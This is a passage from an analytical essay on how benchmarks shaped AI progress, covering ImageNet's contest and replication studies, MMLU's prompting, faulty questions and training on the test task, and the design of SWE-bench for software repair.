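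Companies had taken part from the beginning. In 2010, NEC's American laboratory led the winning team and IBM also entered. A Xerox laboratory won in 2011. After 2012, companies began competing to hire the researchers as well as to win. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton founded DNNresearch soon after their win and sold it, along with AlexNet's code, to Google, where all three went to work. Matthew Zeiler won in 2013 with his own company, Clarifai. Google won in 2014 with an error of 6.7%, ahead of Oxford's 7.3% and Microsoft's 8.1%, and Microsoft won in 2015.

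By then, companies were also comparing their systems with people, based on an experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues. One expert practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 6.8%. A second expert, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%. Early in 2015, researchers at Microsoft and then at Google reported errors just under 5% and presented these results as better than human accuracy.

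The difference was too small to support that claim. With 1,500 photographs, an error of 5.1% has a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.6 points, so the first expert's true error could easily have been 4.5%. The 5.1% also came from only one person, and practice had made a large difference to that person's score. On the 204 photographs that both experts labelled, at least one was right about all but 2.4%. Microsoft's 3.57% later that year was clearly better than the first expert's result, but only on this task. As Olga Russakovsky pointed out in 2015, people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and understand the context of a picture.

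Since 2011 the organisers had kept the test labels secret, so teams could learn their scores only by submitting answers to a server. The organisers allowed two submissions a week, to discourage teams from adjusting their systems to the test photographs. In their paper they wrote that researchers had never abused the arrangement. In 2015 the organisers excluded the Chinese company Baidu for exceeding the limit.

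A rough calculation suggests how much a company can gain from extra submissions. On 100,000 photographs, an error of 5% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If a company submits 100 equally good systems whose mistakes are independent, the best of them will on average score about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.17 points, better than its true level by luck alone. Real variants of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck would be smaller, although a team that also learned from each score could gain more. A gain this small would not have mattered against AlexNet's ten-point lead. By 2015, though, the leading companies' results were close enough for it to change their order, so a company had reason to spend effort on the ranking itself, which the wish to give customers better photograph search could not explain.

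### What the gains were worth

The rule on submissions did not cover all reported scores. Most researchers developed their models on a separate set of 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels were public, and reported their accuracy on those. After years of this, scores might have risen because researchers had fitted their models to these particular photographs.

To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the ImageNet team had used, and took only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They hired Mechanical Turk workers and gave them the original instructions. They then tested dozens of models from a decade of research, including AlexNet and a version of the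 older hand-designed methods.

Every model did worse on the new photographs, by about 11 to 14 points. Here are the top-1 accuracies of four of them:

| Model | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features (Fisher vectors) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best model on the original set (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

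Recht and colleagues put the loss at about five years of progress. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the contest's winner in 2013. But the models kept almost the same order, and a straight line described the relation between the two scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the original photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones.

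To explain the drop, the researchers split it into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the much larger populations of photographs the two sets were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of fitting models to the old test photographs, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is luck in drawing the new set. With 10,000 photographs, luck could account for about one percentage point, but not for 11 points.

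The two remaining explanations are that models had been fitted to the old photographs or that the new ones were harder. Recent models lost slightly less accuracy than AlexNet. If fitting were the cause, they should have lost the most, because developers had had more years to tune them to the old photographs. The researchers could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates. They concluded that the new photographs were a little harder because of small differences in how workers had selected them. The comparison can't rule out an equal amount of fitting in every model, but it is strong evidence that fitting did not produce the progress.

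Carry-over is the share of a gain that also appears on a fresh test. From AlexNet to the best model of 2018, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original photographs and 28.2 on the new ones, a carry-over of 1.07. From the hand-designed features to AlexNet, the gains were 21.4 and 19.9 points, a carry-over of 0.93, so nearly all of AlexNet's advantage held on photographs its makers had never seen. This second figure is less certain, because the researchers had to write their own version of the older method, and their version scored well below the published results.

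The new photographs came from the same source and showed the same 1,000 kinds of object, so they left open whether the gains helped with other visual tasks. Some evidence comes from the contest's object detection task, introduced in 2013, in which a program had to find every object of 200 kinds in a cluttered scene and draw a box around it. The score, called mean average precision, rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms. NEC's score rose from 19.6% to 20.9% in 2013 when it added the classification photographs to its training data, and the University of Amsterdam team's rose from 32.0% to 35.4% in the same way in 2014.

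AlexNet's design was more useful than these modest gains suggest. When the Toronto team presented its result in 2012, researchers objected that a method for naming the main object in a picture might be of little use for anything else. Within about a year and a half, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley showed that AlexNet could also be used for detection, adapting it to achieve the best results yet on PASCAL VOC.

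For most of the decade, researchers assumed that a model with a better ImageNet score would also be better at other tasks. According to a 2019 conference paper that Dotan and Milli quote, nobody had tested this assumption systematically. The paper's own experiments on twelve other image collections largely supported it for classification.

The last few percentage points of progress were less meaningful than the first. In 2017, 29 of the 38 teams had more than 95% accuracy, and the organisers ended the contest because it was no longer a challenge. Researchers later estimated that over 6% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. People shown both the original label and the prediction of a leading 2020 model tended to prefer the model's prediction.

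### Whether neural networks were winning anyway

The skill was real, but researchers might have acquired it at about the same time without ImageNet. People who doubt this cite the low opinion most vision researchers had of neural networks. In the prologue to the reprinted AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field believed that such a system required careful design by people who understood the task.

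Jitendra Malik of Berkeley was one of the sceptics. When Hinton asked colleagues in 2011 what it would take to convince them, Malik suggested PASCAL VOC, then ImageNet after Hinton replied that the PASCAL dataset was too small. Sutskever then persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written graphics-processor code for small networks, to train a large one on ImageNet. This is unusually direct evidence of a benchmark's influence, since the team chose its project partly because a sceptic had named the test that would change his mind. However, the people involved told the story after AlexNet had become famous. Hinton had also been working on neural networks since the 1980s, so ImageNet influenced what his group built next but was not the source of its belief in the method.

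LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, also credit the contest. They write that convolutional networks were "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until 2012. All three had spent years on the losing side of this argument, so they knew the resistance well but had some reason to remember it as stronger than it was. Malik, who was on the other side, gives an account that agrees with theirs.

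The entrants' shift to deep networks is only partial evidence that researchers changed their methods. Only one team used a deep network in 2012, and nearly all did in 2014, but there were also six times as many teams in 2014. Some of the new teams may have already worked on neural networks and entered because they could now win. At least one established group did change its approach. Oxford's vision group came third in 2012 with hand-designed features, and in 2014 it took second place in classification with networks of up to 19 layers. The change was also easy to make because the Toronto team had published its code.

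However, neural networks were already succeeding outside ImageNet. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland used them to win four smaller computer-vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012. The AlexNet paper describes part of its design as somewhat similar to the group's work. One of the group's networks ran 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor, and other researchers had trained networks on graphics processors as early as 2006. Zeiler, the 2013 ImageNet winner, recalls very promising results in speech recognition shortly before AlexNet.

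These earlier wins show that the method worked and that the hardware was available, so someone would very likely have trained a large network on photographs within a few years. But four victories in 16 months had not persuaded most vision researchers, and Zeiler says that the speech results "didn't take off publicly as much" as the ImageNet win. Dotan and Milli conclude that a win alone does not explain the shift, and that ImageNet's much larger dataset was an important difference. Another possible explanation is that the earlier wins were too recent, since researchers need a year or two to repeat a result and change their methods. If so, vision might have been about to change when AlexNet appeared.

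Speech recognition is the best available comparison, because researchers there were turning to neural networks at about the same time without ImageNet. This suggests that computer vision did not need ImageNet to make the same change. It is weaker evidence that vision needed no benchmark at all, since speech researchers had been competing on common tests since the 1980s.

### Separating the training data from the contest

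ImageNet was both a training dataset and a contest, and the two could have had different effects. For a while, researchers had each without the other, which allows a rough comparison.

Vision researchers respected the PASCAL VOC contest, which began in 2005, but Hinton thought its 20,000 images were too few for the kind of network he wanted to train. The difficulty of training AlexNet supports his view. Even with 1.2 million images, the network overfitted badly unless the team added shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Without those copies, the team would have had to make the network much smaller.

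Researchers could also use the ImageNet data without entering the contest. The version from autumn 2009 had 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories, and anyone could train on half of them and test on the other half. The best published top-1 error on this version was 78.1% until AlexNet reached 67.4%. The Toronto team could therefore have shown a lead of nearly 11 points outside the contest. However, rivals might have disputed the result because each team divided the photographs in its own way. In the contest, every team had the same photographs and deadline, the organisers withheld the answers, and the leading groups had tried their best to win.

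The contest and its more than a million training photographs were not enough at first, and entries using hand-designed features won in both 2010 and 2011. That changed in 2012, when a team with fast graphics-processor code and confidence in neural networks took part.

The evidence suggests that the dataset mattered more than the contest. In the epilogue of the reprinted paper, the Toronto team calls Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". A network like AlexNet would probably have performed much worse without it. The network would have worked just as well had there been no contest, and other researchers could have repeated the result with the published code, though perhaps a year or two later.

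The contest seems to have mattered more after 2012. The winning error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014. The organisers used the same training and test photographs throughout, so the improvement came not from more data but from better network designs and more computing power, and the yearly ranking gave companies a reason to invest in both. Researchers at OpenAI later estimated that the computing power behind the most prominent AI systems had doubled about every two years before 2012, and about every three and a half months afterwards. ImageNet was the first widely noticed demonstration that larger networks and more data improved results, but it was not the only reason for this increase, since neural networks were soon succeeding at other tasks too.

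Without ImageNet, computer vision would most likely still have turned to neural networks, but a few years later. The necessary hardware was spreading, networks were winning smaller contests, and other large collections of labelled images were coming. Microsoft COCO appeared in 2014 with 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects, although its makers had ImageNet as a model. Andrew Gordon Wilson's guess that the field might have taken "many more years" to embrace deep learning seems too long for vision, given what Schmidhuber's group had already done.

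ImageNet mainly affected the methods of computer vision, leading researchers to adopt neural networks sooner than they otherwise would have. Recognising objects in photographs had been a central goal of the field long before 2009, with standard datasets since at least 2004, and companies wanted it for searching and sorting pictures. ImageNet probably added only a few new goals, such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog, for which there was little demand. By 2014, fine distinctions between similar animals caused 37% of the first human expert's mistakes and only 7% of GoogLeNet's.

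## MMLU: how much of the rise came from training for the exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) came with almost no training material, unlike ImageNet, which included more than a million photographs to learn from. Its makers wanted to measure what language models had already learned from text on the web. Between 2020 and the end of 2023, developers' best reported score rose from under 50% to 90%. Models grew much larger over those years, but some developers also began to train them on material that resembled the exam.

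### The exam and its first results

By 2020, the best language models had beaten people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and had reached human level on its harder successor about as quickly. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued that such tests left out most of the material the models were trained on. Developers trained them on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, while the tests mainly covered common sense and language understanding.

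The new test covered 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam, undergraduate course questions and exercises for readers of Oxford University Press books. Of these, 14,079 made up the test itself, with at least 100 per subject. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

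Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with no special training got 34.5% on MMLU. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated that experts would get 89.8%, without having any sit the test. For each source exam, it used the 95th-percentile score where one could be found, such as about 87% for medical licensing, and otherwise what it called an educated guess.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The three smaller ones scored between 25% and 26%. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), scored 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and it did better in college medicine than in elementary mathematics.

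In the paper that introduced MMLU, UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, beating the much larger GPT-3, whose 43.9% is usually quoted as the starting point. UnifiedQA's developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets, meaning that they took an already trained model and trained it further on this narrower set of examples. Even the smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, got 29.3%, more than a GPT-3 model 200 times its size. Practice at answering questions therefore helped MMLU scores a good deal from the beginning.

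Hendrycks and colleagues noticed this but expected practice to have limits. They trained a small model called RoBERTa on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% on the professional law questions. Training it first on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score to 36.1%. They argued that nobody could learn all of the law from practice tests, so future models would have to learn more from general reading.

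### How the prompt changes the score

One of the high school mathematics questions uses invented units. Four daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the model has to convert 42 baps into daps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Forty-two baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps, so the answer is C.

In the standard format, the prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Up to five solved questions follow, then the new question with its lettered options, and finally the word "Answer:". A language model gives a probability to every next piece of text. The scoring program compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. The model has to pick C immediately, without first converting baps into yaps.

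Researchers call a prompt with five solved questions 5-shot and a prompt with none zero-shot. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with solved questions and about 37.7% without them. The model was the same both times, so the six-point gain came from the solved questions, which showed what an answer should look like.

A cloze prompt omits the lettered options. The scoring program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer ("28", "21", "40" or "30") as a continuation of the question. A model can do well at this without having learned to match answers to letters.

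With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its working before it answers. Each conversion in the question about daps is easy, and the model can use the result of one in the next. The tester can also have the model work through the question several times and take the most common answer.

### From research papers to product launches

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first used MMLU to compare its own models. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), its model Chinchilla scored 67.6%, 7.6 points more than Gopher, a DeepMind model four times as large. Chinchilla also beat an expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, more than a year early. The paper was about how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, and the MMLU result was part of the evidence for DeepMind's answer. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four subjects,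 including college mathematics and formal logic, which is some evidence that DeepMind did not build it to raise its MMLU score.

OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and MMLU scores soon became a standard part of model launches. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists GPT-4, Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 as models whose developers featured the benchmark prominently. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, technology executives also recited their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders. MMLU was therefore a prominent target from about 2023, more than two years after its release.

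The best-known claim about an MMLU score came in December 2023, when Google said in its launch post, *Introducing Gemini*, that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test. On its product page, Google compared the score with 89.8% for experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, and noted that earlier models' results used different prompting techniques.

GPT-4's 86.4% was a 5-shot score. For Gemini Ultra, Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes a more elaborate method:

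1. The model writes a number of separate chains of working, for example 8 or 32, each ending in an answer.
2. If enough of the chains agree, their shared answer counts.
3. If too few agree, the program ignores the chains and takes the answer the model would have given immediately.

Google chose the level of agreement by trying the method on MMLU's validation questions, a separate set of 1,540 that the makers had provided for such tuning. The headline score used 32 chains per question. The technical report also has results for both models under both methods:

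| Model | 5-shot, immediate answer | 32 chains of working |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with the standard prompt but lost by the same margin with Google's prompting method. The product page compared Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one. Google's method raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9, perhaps because Google had developed it with its own model. In a blog post that Future Timeline (2023) quoted, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, openly presented the method as a "new benchmark approach to MMLU" and said it let Gemini think more carefully before answering difficult questions.

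The comparison with people was weaker still. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, about 0.25 points above the figure for experts. On roughly 14,000 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,000)), so the lead could be due to chance. The figure for experts was also partly a guess, and it describes 57 specialists, each answering questions in one field.

### Faulty questions

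Some of the official answers were also wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts found faults in more than 9% of them. The sample overrepresented small subjects, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, including 33% that had the wrong official answer, 14% that were unclear, and 4% that had more than one correct option. The error rate was above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and above 10% in professional law, business ethics and formal logic.

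Many of the errors came from copying. In some chemistry questions that ran over several lines, the end of the question became option A and the original option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included. The law questions don't specify that US law applies.

Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors distort rankings, but part of their evidence is doubtful. They compare ten leading models' published scores for a subject with their scores on only its error-free questions. On human sexuality, GPT-4 drops from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause this drop only if at least 84% of the subject's questions were faulty, and even in virology just 57% were. The published scores came from a separate evaluation project, so the drop probably reflects a difference between the two test runs.

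When only the 43 sound virology questions out of 100 are counted, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model moves from eighth among the ten models to joint first, with 93%. With so few questions, a single answer separates 93% from 91%, so the audit is better evidence about the questions than about which model is best.

The errors also lower the highest score a model can earn by knowing the right answers. A model that answered every sound question correctly would get about 93.5%, plus whatever it gained by luck or memory on the faulty ones. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers. That is plausible for logic, but in law a model that assumes US law applies would also give the official answer.

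### How MMLU left the launch tables

Leading models were scoring near 90%, so scores had little room to rise. OpenAI still listed MMLU when it launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but the model's 90.2% was almost exactly what Google had reported 16 months earlier. Anthropic's launch table for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published two months before GPT-4.1, listed a multilingual version of the test instead of the English one.

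Harder tests replaced MMLU. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, offers ten options per question, which reduces the score for guessing from 25% to 10%. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, switched to it in a June 2024 revision of its public leaderboard, saying that some newer models may have trained on the old benchmarks' data or on something very similar. Some of MMLU's authors later helped write Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still.

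By May 2026, this whole type of test was in trouble. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours. It recommends giving up at least one of those features.

### What developers were already doing

Developers were pursuing broad knowledge before MMLU existed. OpenAI published GPT-3 a few months before the test came out, so it could not have built the model to do well on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test around the material such models were already trained on.

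Early scores also rose with model size, without any sign of special preparation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 25% in every group of subjects, while the full-sized models did far better, especially in the humanities and social sciences. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that MMLU accuracy stayed near 25% until pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell to about 2.2. Training a larger model on more text lowers this loss, whatever tests the developer plans to report.

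Some other training choices resembled exam preparation more closely. *UL2* (2022), a Google paper, compares variants of the company's T5 model. One that had learned only to continue text scored 27.5% on MMLU. T0, a variant fine-tuned to carry out tasks without solved examples, scored up to 36.9%. This fine-tuning was also useful for making models follow instructions, so we can't tell from the nine-point difference why developers used it.

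Google's Gemini report shows how much a developer could learn about the effect of its training data on test scores. Google trained smaller models on different mixtures of data to choose its training mixture, and gave more weight to "domain-relevant data" towards the end of training. The report doesn't identify the tests that guided these choices. Google also removed any test questions it found in the data.

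In a separate trial, Google gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web pages that matched the training set of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model then scored 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Google took this as a warning that benchmark results depend on what goes into the training data, and reported a HellaSwag score without the extra material.

From late 2023, other developers began to mention exam-like training more openly in their reports. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected several examples. The general training data for Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instructions with example answers, which earlier developers had mostly kept for a later stage. Stability AI reworded some of the training text for StableLM 2 to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking which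 mixtures led to the best benchmark scores.

Filtering web pages for quality could have a similar effect. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier had picked for their educational value, and promoted it partly by citing the higher MMLU scores of models trained on it. Another dataset, DCLM-Baseline, consists of web pages chosen for their resemblance to a popular set of instructions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that such "higher quality" data raises scores largely because it contains more material like the test. But a textbook page also teaches a model more than an advertisement does, so a company selling an assistant would want the textbook page anyway.

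### The experiment on training for the test

To find out how much this preparation raised scores, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which hadn't yet been turned into chat assistants. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention the new practices.

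A newer model might score higher simply because its developer had used more computing power. The researchers therefore estimated the computation behind each model as

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer Llama 3 has only 8 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which makes 7.2 × 10²³. The two count as similar in this comparison, and they also had similar scores.

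The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and r is the score for guessing. Accuracy stays at r until computation passes threshold c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. ε is random variation. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

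Next, the researchers trained every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests and trained each model on them three times. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some that had scored at the level of guessing gained more than ten points. Afterwards, older and newer models trained with equal computation differed by about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance.

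They also tried to reproduce the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU than the originals, slightly more than the newer models' advantage. When both the copies and the originals then received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Newer models could have gained the same advantage by memorising test questions, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests. ARC Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI, has school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Testers normally give both in cloze form, so the researchers rewrote them with lettered options. They also gave MMLU in cloze form.

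| Test and format | Difference between newer and older models | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, cloze | 0.1 points | – |
| ARC Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | – |
| MMLU, lettered options | 6.8 to 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 |

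With cloze prompts, the differences between newer and older models on all three older tests were too small to be significant, but newer models were far ahead when the same questions had lettered options. Memorising MMLU would not explain why they led on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag only when those tests had lettered options. Newer models were mainly better at multiple choice, and their advantage didn't necessarily reflect more knowledge.

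Giving the models equal practice did less to close the gap on MMLU-Pro, where newer models kept a statistically significant lead of 2.4 points. The researchers think their practice questions were a poor match, since most had only four options. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, although newer models may also have been slightly better at the harder questions.

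Choosing November 2023 as the dividing line made little difference. With September 2023 instead, the lead on MMLU was 7.4 points before practice and 1.4 after, and with January 2024 it was 5.6 and 1.1. The researchers also divided the models by language, and those trained on both Chinese and English text led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points before practice and 0.9 after. Since the two ways of dividing the models overlap, the language result isn't independent confirmation of the date result.

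Fine-tuning might have hidden a real advantage by damaging the newer models. Several, including Llama 3 and Gemma, got worse when fine-tuned with the usual settings, so the researchers had to use gentler ones. They then gave newer models a further advantage by choosing the best setting for each, and still found a difference of only half a point. The cloze results are more reassuring because they involved no fine-tuning and also showed almost no lead for the newer models.

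The researchers need stronger assumptions to attribute the whole advantage to training on the test task. They must assume that practice after general training has about the same effect as similar material mixed in earlier, and that every model had enough practice for more to make no difference. Under these assumptions, they attribute 7.1 points of the lead on MMLU to training on the test task and −0.4 points to everything else. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, so a real improvement of about one point is still possible.

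Related studies support parts of this explanation, though they don't repeat the comparison of older and newer models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when one model became able to use facts in different kinds of task during training. The model could use them to complete sentences after 70,000 training steps, to answer open questions after 85,000, and to answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. This suggests that knowing a fact and picking the letter of the right answer are partly separate skills, at least in that model.

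In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained a half-billion-parameter model 80 times on data that was 10% MMLU examples. Some runs scored near 0% because the model didn't answer in the right format, while others reached 25% or more. Larger models learned the format reliably from the same data. Adding MMLU examples improved the small model in much the same way as making it larger.

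This also changes how to interpret the sudden rise in early scores as models grew. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models began to beat guessing when their training used about 10²² operations. After practice on 64,000 questions, models trained with less than a twentieth of that computation could beat guessing, and accuracy then rose steadily with computation. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found a similar shift in models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models that scored no better than guessing in 2020 may have done so only because they could not use the answer letters.

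### How much of the rise, and whether MMLU caused it

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the 5-shot score rose by 42.5 points, from 43.9% to 86.4%. If training for the exam raised GPT-4's score about as much as it raised the newer open models' scores, it accounts for roughly 7 of those points, or a sixth of the rise. This estimate is rough because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data and the experiment included no model of that size. The way Google asked the questions added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score, bringing it to 90%.

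Preparation had a much larger share among open models trained with equal computing power, accounting for nearly all the measured improvement after November 2023. In the experiment, it also changed the models' rankings, by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Giving every model the same practice before comparing them would correct for this, but fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on specialised chips, compared with 400 hours for all the testing.

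The experiment can't show why developers included this material. A company that wants its assistant to answer questions has good reason to train it on questions and answers, and many widely used instruction datasets include the training sets of older benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a model on multiple-choice questions without thinking of MMLU. The gap was even larger on GSM8K, so MMLU wasn't the only test whose format was entering the training data.

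Still, ordinary customer demand is a poor explanation for a lead that nearly disappears when the answer letters are removed. Customers seldom need a model to choose between four lettered answers, but that skill raised models' scores in launch tables and on the leaderboard for open models. Developers also chose data by benchmark scores, so MMLU and similar tests probably redirected some effort towards the exam format. Google's method for Gemini Ultra is a clearer case, because the company tuned the method on MMLU's own validation questions.

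There is little sign that MMLU redirected effort towards broad knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to concentrate on law and moral judgement, where models were weak. But DeepMind's next large gain, with Chinchilla, came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and Chinchilla did worse than the earlier Gopher on moral scenarios. Without MMLU, developers would almost certainly have gone on building larger models that knew more, and used some other exam to advertise them.

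## SWE-bench: from an overlooked paper to training data for coding agents

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. Many companies would pay for that ability, so the benchmark's influence on developers is harder to separate from customer demand than it is with MMLU. Some of the best evidence of that influence comes from training data. From late 2024, researchers built tens of thousands of practice tasks in SWE-bench's format, and ordinary demand for coding tools doesn't fully explain why they used that format.

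### How the benchmark works

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. When users find a fault or want a new feature, they describe it in an issue. A programmer can respond with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. Many pull requests include unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should.

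*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned these records into a benchmark. John Yang recalls in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* that he and Carlos Jimenez sketched the design on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023. OpenAI had people write the tests for HumanEval, an earlier coding benchmark. The Princeton researchers couldn't afford that, so they looked for tests that programmers had already written.

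The SWE-bench team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. According to Yang, finding the tasks took about a month, and making the results reproducible took another three or four months.

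For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grading program applies the patch and runs tests that the model wasn't given. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, while the rest passed both before and after it and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

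The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The original programmers changed only about 33 lines per fix, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change.

One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for code. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A programmer fixed this by making Sphinx check the setting and, if it was on, treat the section like ordinary parameters. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the benchmark, this task and the full text of the files that needed changing.

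SWE-Llama changed the right function but didn't check whether the setting was on, so Sphinx would have behaved as if it always were. A hidden test ran Sphinx with the setting off and compared the result with the correct documentation. The test failed, so SWE-Llama got no credit, although its patch would probably have helped the user who reported the fault.

Most repositories were far too long for the models of 2023 to read at once, so the researchers used a search program to choose the files whose words best matched each issue. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best with these files, resolving 1.96% of the issues, while ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens of code, it found none of the files that the original programmers had changed for almost half of the issues. But even when the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly those files, it resolved only 4.8% of the issues.

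### What developers were already building

By October 2023, companies were selling AI tools for programmers. OpenAI introduced Codex, a model trained on code, in 2021. GitHub used it in Copilot, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, reports that Copilot gained 400,000 subscribers in the month after its public launch.

OpenAI tested Codex on HumanEval, in which a model writes short functions from descriptions. Jimenez and colleagues call HumanEval the standard benchmark of the time, and note that a few lines of code can solve most problems of this kind. A high score was relevant to code completion, but was little evidence of whether a model could find a bug among thousands of files.

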